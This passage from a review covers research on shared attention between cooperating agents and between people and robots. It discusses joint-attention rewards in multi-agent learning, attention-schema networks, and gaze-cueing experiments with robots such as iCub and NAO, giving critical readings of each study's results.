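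Lee and colleagues rewarded agents for having similar attention maps, instead of changing the networks directly to make the maps more alike at every step, so that agents could accept a mismatch for a while if it led to a higher task reward later. Computing this reward also takes little extra work, because the agents already produce their maps while acting. An earlier method that rewarded agents for influencing one another had to run the networks many more times to estimate what partners would have done otherwise.

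PPO, the common training method used here, adjusts the probabilities of actions. Attention weights are intermediate numbers that help determine an action, rather than actions themselves, so the reward probably changes them only indirectly. The reward directly encourages movements that lead to matching maps, such as walking to a place where both agents will attend to the same stag. This would still help with exploration, but it is further from the simple picture in which two agents first look at the stag together and then decide to hunt it.

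### Three tasks that need a partner

The experiments used small grids, with a new grid generated for each episode. Every agent could see the whole grid. Three of the tasks required coordination.

In Meetup, three agents had to gather at one of three landmarks. They earned reward for moving closer to the landmark nearest to all of them and a bonus when they all arrived. The nearest landmark could change as they moved. In ColorGather, agents collected coins and earned reward for coins of whichever colour the group had collected most. StagHunt used Ann and Ben's payoffs. To catch a stag, one agent had to step onto it while the other stood next to it.

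Lee and colleagues compared their agents with three other kinds. The first learned independently with PPO and had a memory but no attention component. The second used MADDPG, which has a centralised critic, a network that receives all the agents' actions during training and estimates future reward. The third had the full attention network but no joint attention reward, and this comparison is the most informative because only the reward differs.

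| Task | Attention network alone | Effect of adding the joint attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meetup | Scored higher than independent PPO and MADDPG | Better coordination |
| ColorGather | Scored higher than independent PPO and MADDPG | No difference in performance |
| StagHunt | Collected only berries, as the other two baselines did | Agents learned to catch stags |

Much of the improvement over the older methods therefore came from the attention network, which let each agent pick out the important parts of the scene. That is useful whatever its partner is looking at. Lee and colleagues' main comparison, in which joint attention beats a centralised critic, measures the combined effect of the attention network and the reward. The comparison also somewhat favoured their agents. They searched for good training settings for their method but used the default settings for MADDPG, whose agents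 also had no memory. They argue that the tasks didn't require memory, since the agents could see everything.

The lack of a difference in ColorGather makes sense because agents lost nothing by picking up a coin of the wrong colour, so they could do well by collecting whatever was closest. Agents with and without the reward focused on nearby coins about a quarter of the time. Even agents that agreed on a colour would often do better to go after different coins, but the joint attention reward compares locations, so it penalises them for looking at separate coins of that colour. People searching for an O had a similar reason to look at different places. In ColorGather the penalty did no visible harm, perhaps because it was so small.

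The strongest result is in StagHunt, where the agents with the reward learned to hunt and none of the baselines did. This fits the argument about exploration. Each method's average curve comes from five sets of agents, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the difference. In Meetup, two other measures of mismatch worked about as well as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Lee and colleagues explain the result by saying that agents attending to the same thing at the same time are more likely to try actions related to it together. As evidence, they show sample attention maps in which agents with the reward focused on the stag and the area around it, while those without the reward focused on berries. But agents that have learned to hunt stags would attend to stags anyway, so maps from trained agents can't show that shared attention came first. Maps from just before the first successful hunts would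 be better evidence. If the explanation is right, they should converge on the stag before the agents begin to catch it regularly.

Other explanations fit the result. Agents might get matching maps by staying close together, which would also make them meet at a stag more often by chance. A reward for proximity alone would test this. A shared random value like MAVEN's might also be enough, which would make attention just one convenient way to get agents to try the same thing. Lee and colleagues tried neither, so the experiment shows that the joint attention reward helped, but not that attention was the reason.

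### Changing the grid

They next ran the best-performing agents from each method for 30 episodes on grids that differed from those in training. They call this zero-shot performance, but the agents kept the partners they had trained with.

Some of the new grids filled a tenth of the open space with walls, which the agents had never encountered. Others had one or five landmarks instead of three, or different numbers of coins and colours. The attention network matched or beat the older methods in all of these grids, with or without the joint attention reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that attention may help by filtering out irrelevant things such as walls, which would be a benefit of the network rather than of matching a partner's attention.

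Two further tests used modified versions of StagHunt. With only stags on the grid, the agents with the joint attention reward did far better than the rest, because only they had learned to catch stags. With only berries they did worse, because the baseline agents had learned to ignore stags and had spent all of training picking berries. Both results mostly reflect what the agents had practised, but the berry test also shows that agents that had learned to hunt together were worse at a task they could do alone. The tests used only the best agents from each method, so they show little about how a typical set would have done.

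### Learning beside an expert

The fourth task, TaskList, needed no partner. An agent had to complete six steps in a fixed order: find a key, open a door, collect a ball, open a box, put the ball down and reach a goal. A beginner acting at random will rarely complete the sequence. Lee and colleagues placed two beginners on the grid with one expert that had already learned the task.

Beginners with the attention network learned faster beside the expert than from scratch, and those with the joint attention reward learned faster still. The attention network alone again accounts for part of the gain. The extra speed from the reward is plausible because the expert attends to what matters for the next step, so a beginner that matches the expert's attention map is more likely to notice the key before the door.

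This reward works somewhat like the caregiver's feedback to the 2002 version of Nagai's robot. The beginner never sees the expert's map, but its reward depends on how closely it matches that map, so training gives it some information about where the expert is looking. This information is noisy because the reward also depends on how well the beginner matches the other beginner and how well the other beginner matches the expert. Lee and colleagues suggest that matching a median map, or only the most similar partner, might reduce such noise.

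They also expect the reward to become more reliable as the number of agents grows, since more agents would help work out what is important. This would be valuable if true, because exploration is hardest in larger groups. But it depends on most agents attending to something useful, and a large group of beginners could just as well reward one another for looking at the wrong thing.

### Matched by training, not seen by the partner

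By the definition used here, these agents had parallel attention rather than joint attention. They attended to the same thing, but no agent ever received its partner's map as an input. A training program compared the maps and gave the reward. Once training ended, the comparison ended too, and only learned habits could keep the agents' attention aligned.

The agents may have had some indirect evidence of each other's focus, since they could see where their partners were and remember how they had moved. In Meetup, the agents with the joint attention reward attended heavily to one another as well as to the landmark where they were gathering. They may have been using movement to judge where the others were going, as the toddlers in Yu and Smith's study used their parents' hands. One could test this by having one agent change landmarks halfway through and measuring how soon the others' attention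 followed.

Their problem also differed from Ann and Ben's. Ann picked berries because she doubted that Ben had seen the stag, whereas every agent in StagHunt saw the whole grid, including the stags. The baseline agents picked berries because they had never learned that hunting together earned more reward. The joint attention reward helped agents learn this, but the experiment didn't test whether it would help partners who saw different things. Lee and colleagues list the fully visible grids as a limitation.

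All the coordinating partners had also learned together, so they could have settled on habits that only they shared. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, that agents trained with this reward coordinated perfectly with their training partners but only at chance level with agents from other training runs.

No people took part in the experiments. Lee and colleagues hoped to extend the method by inferring what people attend to and training agents, such as household robots and self-driving cars, to maintain joint attention with them. Using their reward unchanged would require a map of the person's attention at every training step. At one step per second, the weight on the reward would take about 55 hours to reach its full value. A robot would probably have to do most of this learning with recorded or simulated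 people, and a recording can't respond when the robot looks at something.

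## Agents that model their own attention, 2023 to 2024

The joint attention reward made agents' attention maps more alike, but it didn't give agents any information about each other's maps. Other researchers have instead given each agent a model of its own attention, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano calls an attention schema. Graziano thinks that people use this model to control their own attention and to predict other people's. If the same holds for machines, an agent that learns to predict its own attention should also become a better partner.

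### From the body schema to the attention schema

Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, compare attention with movement. To pick up a cup, the brain uses a simplified model of where the arm is and how it moves, called the body schema. This works better than trying out muscle forces until one succeeds, but if the model is wrong about where the arm is, the hand misses the cup. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain controls attention in the same way, using a rough model of what it is attending to, how attention tends to change and what effects those changes have. The model leaves out neurons and their signals because the brain doesn't need that detail to direct attention.

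Graziano and Webb mainly want to explain consciousness. In their view, people conclude that they have an inner awareness of things because the brain's simplified model of attention describes it as inner awareness. A second claim is more relevant to cooperation. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports that Graziano and Kastner think the brain uses the same machinery to work out what other people are aware of as it uses for its own awareness. If so, learning to predict one's own attention would also help in predicting a partner's.

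Such a prediction could be more useful than gaze following, which shows Ann only that Ben is looking at the stag now. *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* argues that a useful model of someone's attention also covers how quickly that attention moves between things and how it responds to clutter or to something that stands out. Ann could use such a model to guess that a noise in the bushes is about to distract Ben.

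### Keeping track of one's own attention

Wilterson and Graziano tested the first half of the theory in 2021 with a single agent that had to catch a ball. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, ran a modified version of the experiment. The ball was one black cell falling down a grid, and at every step each of the other cells had a 50% chance of turning black. The agent could move a paddle at the bottom and a small attention window that removed the noise inside it. Wilterson and Graziano had built in an exact record of the window's position. Piefke and colleagues instead gave the agent a black square that it could move freely on a separate grid.

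The agent learned to use the square to track roughly where its attention window was. Another network could predict the window's exact position from the square alone 61% of the time, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. The agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for keeping the ball in its window and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. An agent that trained for about as long without the square scored below zero on both. Replacing the square with a built-in, exact record of the window's position did not improve these scores.

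The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every cell outside the window was black, for example, the window was easy to see and the agent hardly needed a record of its position. A schema therefore seems to help when an agent can't easily tell from the scene where its attention is. A partner's attention is usually even harder to see, but this agent had no partner.

### Five ways to connect attention and control

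Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, applied the idea to groups of agents and compared five designs. Each agent had an attention component that put weights on patches of the scene within the agent's view. All but the first design also had an "internal control", a network that carries information from one step to the next.

| Design | How attention and the internal control connect |
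|---|---|
| 1 | There is only attention |
| 2 | The control processes the scene, then attention selects from the result |
| 3 | Attention selects from the scene, then the control processes the result |
| 4 | Both work on the scene separately, and both inform the action |
| 5 | The control predicts the output of attention and can switch attention weights off |

Only the fifth is an attention schema. Its control network learns to predict the attention component's output by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual output. It also produces a mask, a list with a 1 for each attention weight to keep and a 0 for each one to switch off. If three patches have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the middle patch no longer influences what the agent does.

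In the first task, GhostRun, agents moved around a grid with trees, walls and randomly wandering ghosts. At each step, every agent lost a point for each ghost that any of them could see, plus one point for the step. In the second, MazeCleaners, two agents earned a shared reward for each part of a maze they cleaned. The fifth design did best in both, including in environments that differed from those in training. But Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and the advantages "marginal".

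The fifth design worked best in its original form and in a variant that chose its actions from the predicted output of attention instead of the actual output. Variants that removed the mask, or applied it to the agent's actions or to the output of attention, did less well. So control over the attention weights themselves seems to have mattered.

It is less clear that the schema helped agents understand one another. An agent in GhostRun could do quite well by running from every ghost it saw, whatever its partners were attending to. Agents cleaning a maze have more reason to keep track of their partners, since two agents waste time if they head for the same corridor, but better control of their own attention would help there too. Running each task with a single agent would show how much of the gain had nothing to do with partners. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the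 control network can represent another agent's attention at all.

### Telling real attention from scrambled attention

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Improving How Agents Cooperate*, tested that ability more directly, with a version of Liu's fifth design adapted to pictures. Their first experiment had four steps:

1. They trained networks to sort pictures into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks had a schema and some did not. For those with a schema, sorting counted for 95% of the training objective and predicting their own attention for 5%.
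2. They saved attention maps from each network as it sorted 730 new pictures, and made a scrambled copy of each map. A network in this role was the "sender".
3. They took a "receiver", a network that had learned to sort a different pair of objects, and froze everything except its final layers.
4. They trained those layers to tell real maps from scrambled ones, then tested the receiver on 146 maps that it hadn't seen.

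Ziman and colleagues had earlier given people a similar test. A spotlight moved over a picture, following either a real person's eye movements or the same positions in random order, and participants could tell which more often than chance.

For the networks, a random guess would be right 50% of the time. Each figure below is the average of 27 results.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
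|---|---|---|
| **Sender with a schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without a schema** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Both predictions of the theory held. Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, while giving the receiver one raised it by about 6. The receiver's schema added 10 points when the sender also had one. Otherwise it added less than 2, which could be due to chance. A network that learned about its own attention seems to have learned mostly about attention that worked like its own. An agent with a schema might therefore gain little insight into a partner of another design, let alone into a person.

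The large sender effect may come from masking rather than predictability. A schema network's mask sets some of its attention weights to zero, and Farrell and colleagues saved its maps after this step. The other networks had no mask, so their maps lacked these zeros. If the zeros form a regular pattern, scrambling would disrupt it in an easily detectable way. Saving the schema networks' maps before masking would test this, as would adding similar zeros to the other networks' maps.

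Farrell and colleagues checked whether a schema helps simply by making a network more complex. Networks with schemas were no better at sorting pictures, or at learning to sort a second pair of objects after the first, which involved the same kind of retraining as the attention test. This is reasonable evidence that the added complexity wasn't a general advantage, although Farrell and colleagues rightly treat null results with caution. A stricter control would add an equally large module that predicts something other than attention.

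### Colouring a picture together

Recognising a scrambled map is still a long way from working with a partner, so Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour pictures together. On each turn, both networks chose some pixels to paint. Each could see what the other had painted on earlier turns, but not what it was choosing now. Both then received the same reward:

R = 0.5 × new pixels ÷ (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

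New pixels are those not painted before, and overlapping pixels are those both networks chose on that turn. With 100 new pixels and an overlap of 10, the reward is 50 ÷ 18, or about 2.8. Cutting the overlap to 5 raises the reward to 50 ÷ 9.5, or about 5.3.

| Overlapping pixels, with 100 new pixels | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.6 |

The first overlapping pixel cuts the reward by almost two-thirds, so a network does better if it works out where its partner will paint and paints elsewhere. Farrell and colleagues trained each kind of pair 15 times and averaged the results over all of training.

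| Pair | Average reward | Average overlapping pixels per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Both with a schema | 2.04 | 54.5 |
| One with a schema | 1.91 | 54.9 |
| Neither with a schema | 1.76 | 57.8 |

Pairs with two schemas earned 16% more than pairs with none, while their overlap was only 6% lower. Putting the average overlaps into the formula, with the number of new pixels held fixed, gives a gain of about 6%. This estimate is rough because the game scores each turn separately, but it suggests that less overlap explains only part of the extra reward. Adding the second schema to pairs that had one also raised the reward by 7% while barely changing the overlap. Pairs with two schemas may have earned the rest by painting more, since their selections grew later in training even as their overlap fell.

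Because the averages include early training, they also mix how fast the pairs learned with how good they became.

The mixed pairs are the most informative because their two members behaved so differently. The network with the schema came to paint few pixels on each turn, while its partner without one painted more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner could predict the schema network's choices and so could safely paint a large area around them, but the schema network couldn't predict its partner as well and had to paint cautiously. If so, a schema helps an agent be predicted more than it helps the agent predict others, as in the first experiment.

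However, nobody measured prediction directly. The reward formula also favours pairs in which one network does most of the painting, because a network that paints very little causes little overlap. Once one network began to paint less, for whatever reason, its partner could have learned to paint more without predicting anything. To separate these explanations, one could train an outside network to guess each painter's next choice and compare its accuracy for painters with and without schemas.

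Whichever explanation is right, the task rewards networks for choosing different places, so it doesn't test the benefit of sharing a focus. People searching a screen together similarly did best when they divided it between them. Rewarding the networks for matching attention maps would probably have made the overlap worse. The experiment does support the value of knowing what a partner will attend to, but only indirectly, because the networks saw only each other's earlier painting and never each other's attention.

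### Why a self-model might make an agent easier to predict

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, propose a reason. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, sort small photographs or judge whether film reviews were favourable. Some networks also had to predict the activity of their own inner layers. A network can reduce its error on this second task by predicting better or by making its activity easier to predict. For example, a unit whose activity stays near 5 is easier to predict than one that jumps between 0 and 10.

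The networks that predicted themselves seem to have become simpler. In all three tasks, they had a narrower spread of weights in their final layer and scored lower on a more theoretical measure of complexity. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed about the same, but it collapsed in the smallest digit-reading networks when self-prediction counted for too much of the training.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that such networks should also be easier for others to predict, but they didn't test this with partners. A partner needs to predict what the agent will do next, and simpler inner activity may not make that easier. In the digit-reading networks, the layer that made the prediction also received the activity it had to predict as input, which a partner can't access.

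Another method is to reward agents directly for being predictable, as *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did. Each agent saw only part of its surroundings and earned extra reward when its next observation was close to what its neighbours would have predicted. In one task, three agents had to occupy three goals at once. Neighbours should expect the agent closest to a goal to go there, and if it reliably does, they can look for other goals.

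In practice, an agent had no access to its neighbours' predictions, so it estimated them by applying its own prediction model to what both agents could see. This is close to Graziano's idea of using one mechanism for oneself and for others, and it has a similar weakness. The method scaled well as Ma and colleagues added agents, except in a task where the agents had different abilities.

On the three-goal task, one version of this reward raised the average score from 139.1 to 155.9. That gap is slightly larger than its standard error of about 15, so it could be due to chance, though the method also did well in most of the other tasks. The prediction model's inputs included the action the agent had taken, so strictly speaking, the reward favoured actions with predictable results, which isn't quite the same as favouring predictable choices.

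People seem to make themselves predictable on purpose. When two people try to press buttons at the same moment, they tend to speed up, which makes their timing more regular.

But predictability is not always enough. In the colouring game, almost any regular habit helps, because the partner can paint somewhere else. In the stag hunt, if Ben always picks berries, Ann can predict him perfectly, but they still never catch a stag.

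### What later work adds

Nobody seems to have repeated the colouring experiment independently. An independent replication would be worthwhile because Graziano, who proposed the theory, co-wrote both the Farrell and Premakumar papers. Farrell and colleagues revised their paper in August 2025, and its title is now the more cautious *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*.

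Others have described the evidence more confidently than it deserves. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, write that attention schemas have "consistently" improved cooperation in artificial networks. Two of the four experiments they cite are the ball-catching ones, which had a single agent. Premakumar and colleagues cite Liu's experiment as evidence that a schema greatly improves performance when agents must cooperate, but Liu and colleagues found only marginal advantages.

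Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) found new evidence that a schema can also help a network working alone. In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, they added a module that compresses a network's attention pattern into a limited set of codes and then rebuilds it. On a test with two questions about clusters of dots, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 96.7%. Other gains were tiny, such as from 83.44% to 83.46% on images of eye disease, and some gains on language tasks were not statistically significant. The module differs from Farrell's, so the results don't contradict her finding that schemas made no difference to sorting pictures. But they make it riskier to assume that a schema helps in a group task by improving agents' understanding of their partners, since it may instead help each agent do its own part better.

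Agents may not need a schema to model their partners, either. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes ordinary agents with a memory that trained with partners of differing ability and were rewarded only for the task. The agents developed internal representations of what each partner was good at, and these also worked for new partners. This happened only when the agents could influence who did which part of the task. Giving agents a reason to track their partners may provide some of the intended benefits of a built-in schema.

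In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), agents based on language models tried to predict a partner's next action. They had a complete, correct and constantly updated picture of the world, but still got even the type of action wrong more than half the time. An agent that is hard to predict could therefore hinder its partners even when they have full information about the scene.

None of these experiments tested whether an agent with an attention schema is easier for a person to work with. According to *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people commonly report that AI teammates must be predictable, but few experiments have tested whether predictability improves team performance. There is better evidence that teams perform well when the program can predict the person.

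## When people use a robot's gaze and when they ignore it, 2018 to 2026

People don't always use a robot's gaze. By 2016, trials with robots such as Leonardo and Simon had shown that a robot's gaze could help people work, mostly when the task was hard or something had gone wrong. Later experiments varied the gaze and the situation to find out when people follow it. Several used iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot with moving eyes, at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT).

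### A robot that is usually right

In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), 49 people sorted blue and yellow cubes while the robot iCub sat opposite them. A screen lay flat between them, with a box at each side. Next to each box, the screen showed a bar that was part blue and part yellow. Someone with a blue cube had to drop it into the box beside the bar with more blue. The two bars differed by 1 to 4 percentage points on hard trials and by 5 to 8 on easy trials.

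Before the person could move the cube, iCub turned its head and eyes towards one of the boxes. It looked at the right box on 80% of trials for 24 people and on 50%, no better than chance, for the other 25. People learned after each trial whether they had chosen correctly, so they could work out how far to trust the robot. The table shows how often they chose the wrong box.

| Trials | Errors when iCub looked at the right box | Errors when iCub looked at the wrong box |
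|---|---|---|
| Hard, iCub right 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Hard, iCub right 50% of the time | 20% | 22% |
| Easy, iCub right 80% of the time | 3% | 4% |
| Easy, iCub right 50% of the time | 4% | 5% |

The direction of the robot's gaze made a clear difference only on hard trials with the reliable robot. Perez-Osorio and colleagues explain this with a "gaze-weighting heuristic", in which people give a partner's gaze more weight the more useful they expect it to be. A hint from a robot that is usually right helps someone who can barely tell the bars apart, but adds little for someone who can already see which bar is bluer. Gaze that is right no more often than chance doesn't help in either case.

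The results are good evidence that people used the reliable robot's gaze, but weaker evidence that it helped them. On hard trials, when the robot looked at the right box, people with the reliable robot had an error rate 4 percentage points lower than the coin-toss group, but the difference was not significant. When it looked at the wrong box, their error rate was significantly higher, by 9 points. If the reliable robot was right on 80% of the hard trials too, their overall error rate on those trials was 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 31, or about 19%, compared with 21% for the coin-toss group. That group is the closest available baseline, because the robot moved its head in every trial.

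The robot's gaze probably also worked differently here than in the trials where people followed a look to find an object. The bars had been on the screen for more than four seconds when iCub began to turn its head, so people had already had time to compare them. A look towards the left box was more like a second opinion than a cue for where to look. Perez-Osorio and colleagues leave open whether the gaze changed people's attention or only their decision. An arrow that was right 80% of the time might have had the same effect, but they didn't test one.

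An earlier version of the task suggests that whether people use a robot's gaze depends on more than its usefulness. In *Temporal interplay between cognitive conflict and attentional markers in social collaboration* (Abubshait, Perez-Osorio and colleagues, 2024), 23 people worked with iCub as a team, while for another 19 the robot was only a passive presence. iCub handed over a cube and then looked at the right or the wrong bin. According to the later paper, people sorted more accurately when it looked at the right bin, and those who shared a score with it relied on its gaze more than those who scored for themselves. Yet the robot's signals were irrelevant to the sorting in both groups, and sharing a score didn't make the signals any more accurate. People may pay more attention to a teammate. The groups were small, though, and the comparison would be worth repeating with a robot whose reliability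 people knew.

### A look that fits the request

A generally reliable robot can still look at something that makes no sense at the moment. Perez-Osorio and colleagues studied this in a second experiment, in which 39 people stood facing iCub across a table that held two transparent bottles. A recorded voice asked for something to drink or something to do the laundry, or remarked that the weather was nice. Coloured light from below then made one bottle look as if it held juice and the other fabric softener.

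iCub looked at one of the bottles. A letter then appeared under one of them for 0.3 seconds, and people pressed a key to say which letter it was. As in a typical gaze cueing test, it appeared where iCub was looking only half the time. Afterwards iCub picked up a bottle and handed it over. The times below are averages in milliseconds.

| Where the letter appeared | iCub had looked there | iCub had looked at the other bottle |
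|---|---|---|
| Under the bottle that fit the request | 424 | 448 |
| Under the bottle that didn't fit | 463 | 466 |
| Under either bottle, after the remark about the weather | 450 | 473 |

When iCub looked at the bottle that fit the request, people responded 42 milliseconds faster if the letter appeared under that bottle than if it appeared under the other one (424 compared with 466). When iCub looked at the wrong bottle, they responded 15 milliseconds slower if the letter appeared under the bottle it looked at (463 compared with 448), a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. The paper's abstract says that gaze sped up responses only when it matched the goal, but gaze also sped them up by about 23 milliseconds when there was no goal to match. The robot's gaze seems to help unless it conflicts with what people expect.

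Perez-Osorio and colleagues take this as a second case of people weighing gaze by its usefulness. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern, which doesn't require anyone to ignore the robot, is that a request for a drink draws attention to the juice whatever the robot does. People answered about 29 milliseconds faster when the letter was under the bottle that fit the request, averaged over where the robot looked, and about 14 milliseconds faster when it was under the bottle the robot looked at, averaged over the two bottles. If the two effects add up, people should answer about 42 milliseconds faster when the letter is under the bottle the robot looks at if that bottle fits the request, and about 15 milliseconds slower if it doesn't, as the experiment found.

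Two findings count against this explanation. The robot's look saved about 24 milliseconds when the letter was under the bottle that fit and only 3 when it was under the other, whereas simple addition predicts equal savings. But the paper reports no direct test of that difference. In an earlier experiment by the same group, in which the agent sometimes looked straight ahead, people weren't reliably faster at the object that fit the request. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether a look at the wrong bottle fails to move people's attention, or moves it but is outweighed by the pull of the right bottle. In either case, a robot's designer can expect no benefit from a look that conflicts with the task.

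The experiment may understate how useful a robot's gaze can be when it matches the robot's next action. iCub handed over the right bottle half the time regardless of where it had looked, so its gaze didn't help people predict what it would do. In ordinary cooperation, people usually look at what they are about to pick up.

### Eye contact and a blocked view

Eye contact can make two partners aware that they share a focus. Kompatsiari, Ciardo and colleagues (2018), in *On the role of eye contact in gaze cueing*, tested whether eye contact changes how people respond to a robot's gaze. The robot, iCub, sat between two screens and used its cameras to find the person's eyes. In some blocks of trials it looked the person in the eye before turning to one of the screens, and in others it looked down first. A letter then appeared on one screen. The table shows how much faster people identified the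 letter when it appeared on the screen iCub had turned to than on the other screen. Each experiment's analysis included 33 people.

| Experiment | After eye contact | After iCub looked down |
|---|---|---|
| Letter where iCub looked on 50% of trials, one second later | 29.5 ms | 6.2 ms |
| Letter where iCub looked on 25% of trials, half a second later | −4.7 ms | 9.2 ms |

Only the 29.5 and the 9.2 differ reliably from zero. In the first experiment, people followed the robot's gaze only after eye contact. In the second, where the robot usually looked the wrong way, eye contact had the opposite effect and stopped people from following its gaze. Kompatsiari and colleagues think people actively suppressed the response. This fits the weighing account quite well if eye contact makes people treat what follows as a message and judge whether it is any good. But the experiments differed both in timing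 and in how often the robot misled people, and either difference could have produced the reversal.

The 9-millisecond benefit at the place the robot looked suggests that robot gaze can move attention by reflex, although Admoni and Scassellati found that it did not. People had good reason not to follow a robot that was wrong three times out of four, and they had little time to decide. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023) points out that the experiments with positive results combined eye movements with head movements or pointing, so the eyes alone may not be enough.

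People rated iCub as more engaging in the blocks with eye contact in both experiments, even when they weren't following its gaze, and the ratings didn't correlate with the size of the cueing effect. Willemse, Marchesi and Wykowska (2018), in *Robot Faces that Follow Gaze Facilitate Attentional Engagement and Increase Their Likeability*, found a similar result with pictures of iCub on a screen. One version of the robot looked at the object the person had just chosen on 80% of trials, and the other looked at the opposite object equally often. The 32 participants preferred the one that followed their gaze and looked back at it sooner, but this history had little effect on how they responded to its gaze in a later cueing test.

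Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023), in *Can the robot “see” what I see?*, tested a different part of joint attention, the belief that the partner can see the object. The small robot NAO turned its head towards one of two screens, and a letter appeared on one of them about a quarter of a second after the head began to move. In half the blocks, barriers hid the screens from the robot. The researchers told participants that the robot's gaze wouldn't predict where the letter would appear.

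When the robot had a clear view of the screen, the 46 people in the analysis responded about 17 milliseconds faster to letters that appeared where it had turned. When its view was blocked, the benefit fell to about 9 milliseconds, which was still reliably above zero. Only part of the effect, then, seems to depend on whether the robot could see the screen. The evidence for the difference is only moderate. In the more conventional of the two analyses, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4.5% of the time. Most participants had taken part in robot research before, and they may have been readier than other people to treat NAO as something that sees.

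Nobody asked the participants what they thought the robot could see. Besides changing beliefs, a barrier puts an object between the robot's head and the screen, which might weaken any directional cue. Researchers could check this by putting a turning arrow behind the same barriers. If the arrow also lost half its effect, beliefs about the robot's sight would not explain the loss.

### Looks that people miss and looks that slow them down

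Differences of 10 or 20 milliseconds help to explain attention, but they wouldn't matter to someone being handed a bottle. Morillo-Mendez, Schrooten and Martinez Mozos (2021), in *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Eye-Gaze from a Social Robot*, found that a robot's gaze saved people much more time in an everyday task. In an online experiment, the humanoid robot Pepper, shown on video, told people which ingredients to click on to make a sandwich. For two sandwiches Pepper looked at the camera throughout, and for two others it turned its head towards each ingredient while naming it.

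The 276 people with complete data took about 2.6 seconds to click on an ingredient when Pepper looked straight ahead and 2.2 seconds when it turned its head. Over two sandwiches, this saved about five seconds out of a minute. The benefit didn't differ significantly between people over 64 and younger adults, even though people follow human gaze less well as they age. But the younger group averaged 53 years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in their twenties.

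Afterwards, 116 people said they hadn't noticed any difference between the two versions of the robot, including 52% of the older group and 30% of the younger one. The robot's gaze had no detectable effect on these people, probably because they watched only the ingredients and so didn't see its head move. If so, the robot could help more people by first getting them to look at it, though for a task this simple, lighting up the ingredient might be quicker.

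Getting people to look at the robot can also have a drawback. Belkaid, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual gaze with a robot affects human neural activity*, had 40 people play Chicken against iCub. In this game, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Each does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if both go straight they crash. Kompatsiari (2022) explains that people had to look at the robot before choosing, so they couldn't avoid its eyes.

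People playing Chicken with iCub chose more slowly when it looked back at them than when it looked away. IIT's own account, *When humans play with a humanoid robot, they delay their decisions*, suggests that they were thinking harder about what the robot would do, or trying to ignore a gaze that was irrelevant to the game. It warns that such a robot could be a distraction in a factory or in air traffic control. Slower decisions aren't necessarily worse, though. Players in Chicken also have conflicting interests, unlike Ann and Ben in the stag hunt, so even a meaningful look might be a bluff.

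Rüppel, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Mutual and Referential Human and Robot Gazes*, found no effect of where a robot mostly looked on how quickly people looked at a word it proposed. Ten people each played a cooperative word-association game with a NAO robot, which used a language model to talk. A game master gave a clue such as "Colorful, 3", and the person and robot discussed which three words on a board it might refer to. The robot looked mostly at the person in one round and mostly at the board in the other. After it proposed a word, people took an average of 1,383 milliseconds to look at that word in the round where it looked mostly at them, and 1,378 in the round where it looked mostly at the board.

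This is weak evidence that robot gaze doesn't help in conversation. The times varied by well over a second, so with ten people the experiment could easily have missed a saving of 150 milliseconds like the one Staudte and Crocker found. More importantly, the robot looked at the board in general and not clearly at the word it was proposing, so people couldn't tell from its gaze where the word was. The weighing account would also predict no benefit in that case. Rüppel and colleagues suggest that the demanding conversation overshadowed the gaze. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it. They also report that people looked at the robot more at the end of a remark when they were asking it to confirm a word (27% of the time against 21%), but the difference was not significant.

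### Where people look while they work with a robot

*I Can See It in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) measured where people looked while playing a geography game with Furhat, a robot head with a face projected onto it. The 52 participants played in three sessions. The person saw a highlighted country on a tablet and described it, and the robot showed its guess on a screen between them. A researcher chose the robot's replies from a prepared list. During the game the robot looked at the shared screen about 98% of the time.

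People who looked more at the shared screen scored higher, and those who looked more at the robot or the tablet scored lower. Perugia and colleagues conclude that shared attention can predict better performance. The relationship is modest, as time spent looking at the screen accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores. Performance may also affect where people look. When the robot guesses well, there is more to watch on the screen, and someone who is stuck might search the tablet for another way to describe a country such as Bolivia.

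Changes over time make it less likely that shared attention caused the higher scores. Between the first and third sessions, the average score rose from about 23 to 31, while the share of time spent looking at the screen fell from 42% to 37%. Practice evidently improved scores without more shared attention. The analysis also seems to treat each person's three sessions as if they came from different people, which makes the relationship between attention and scores look more certain than it is.

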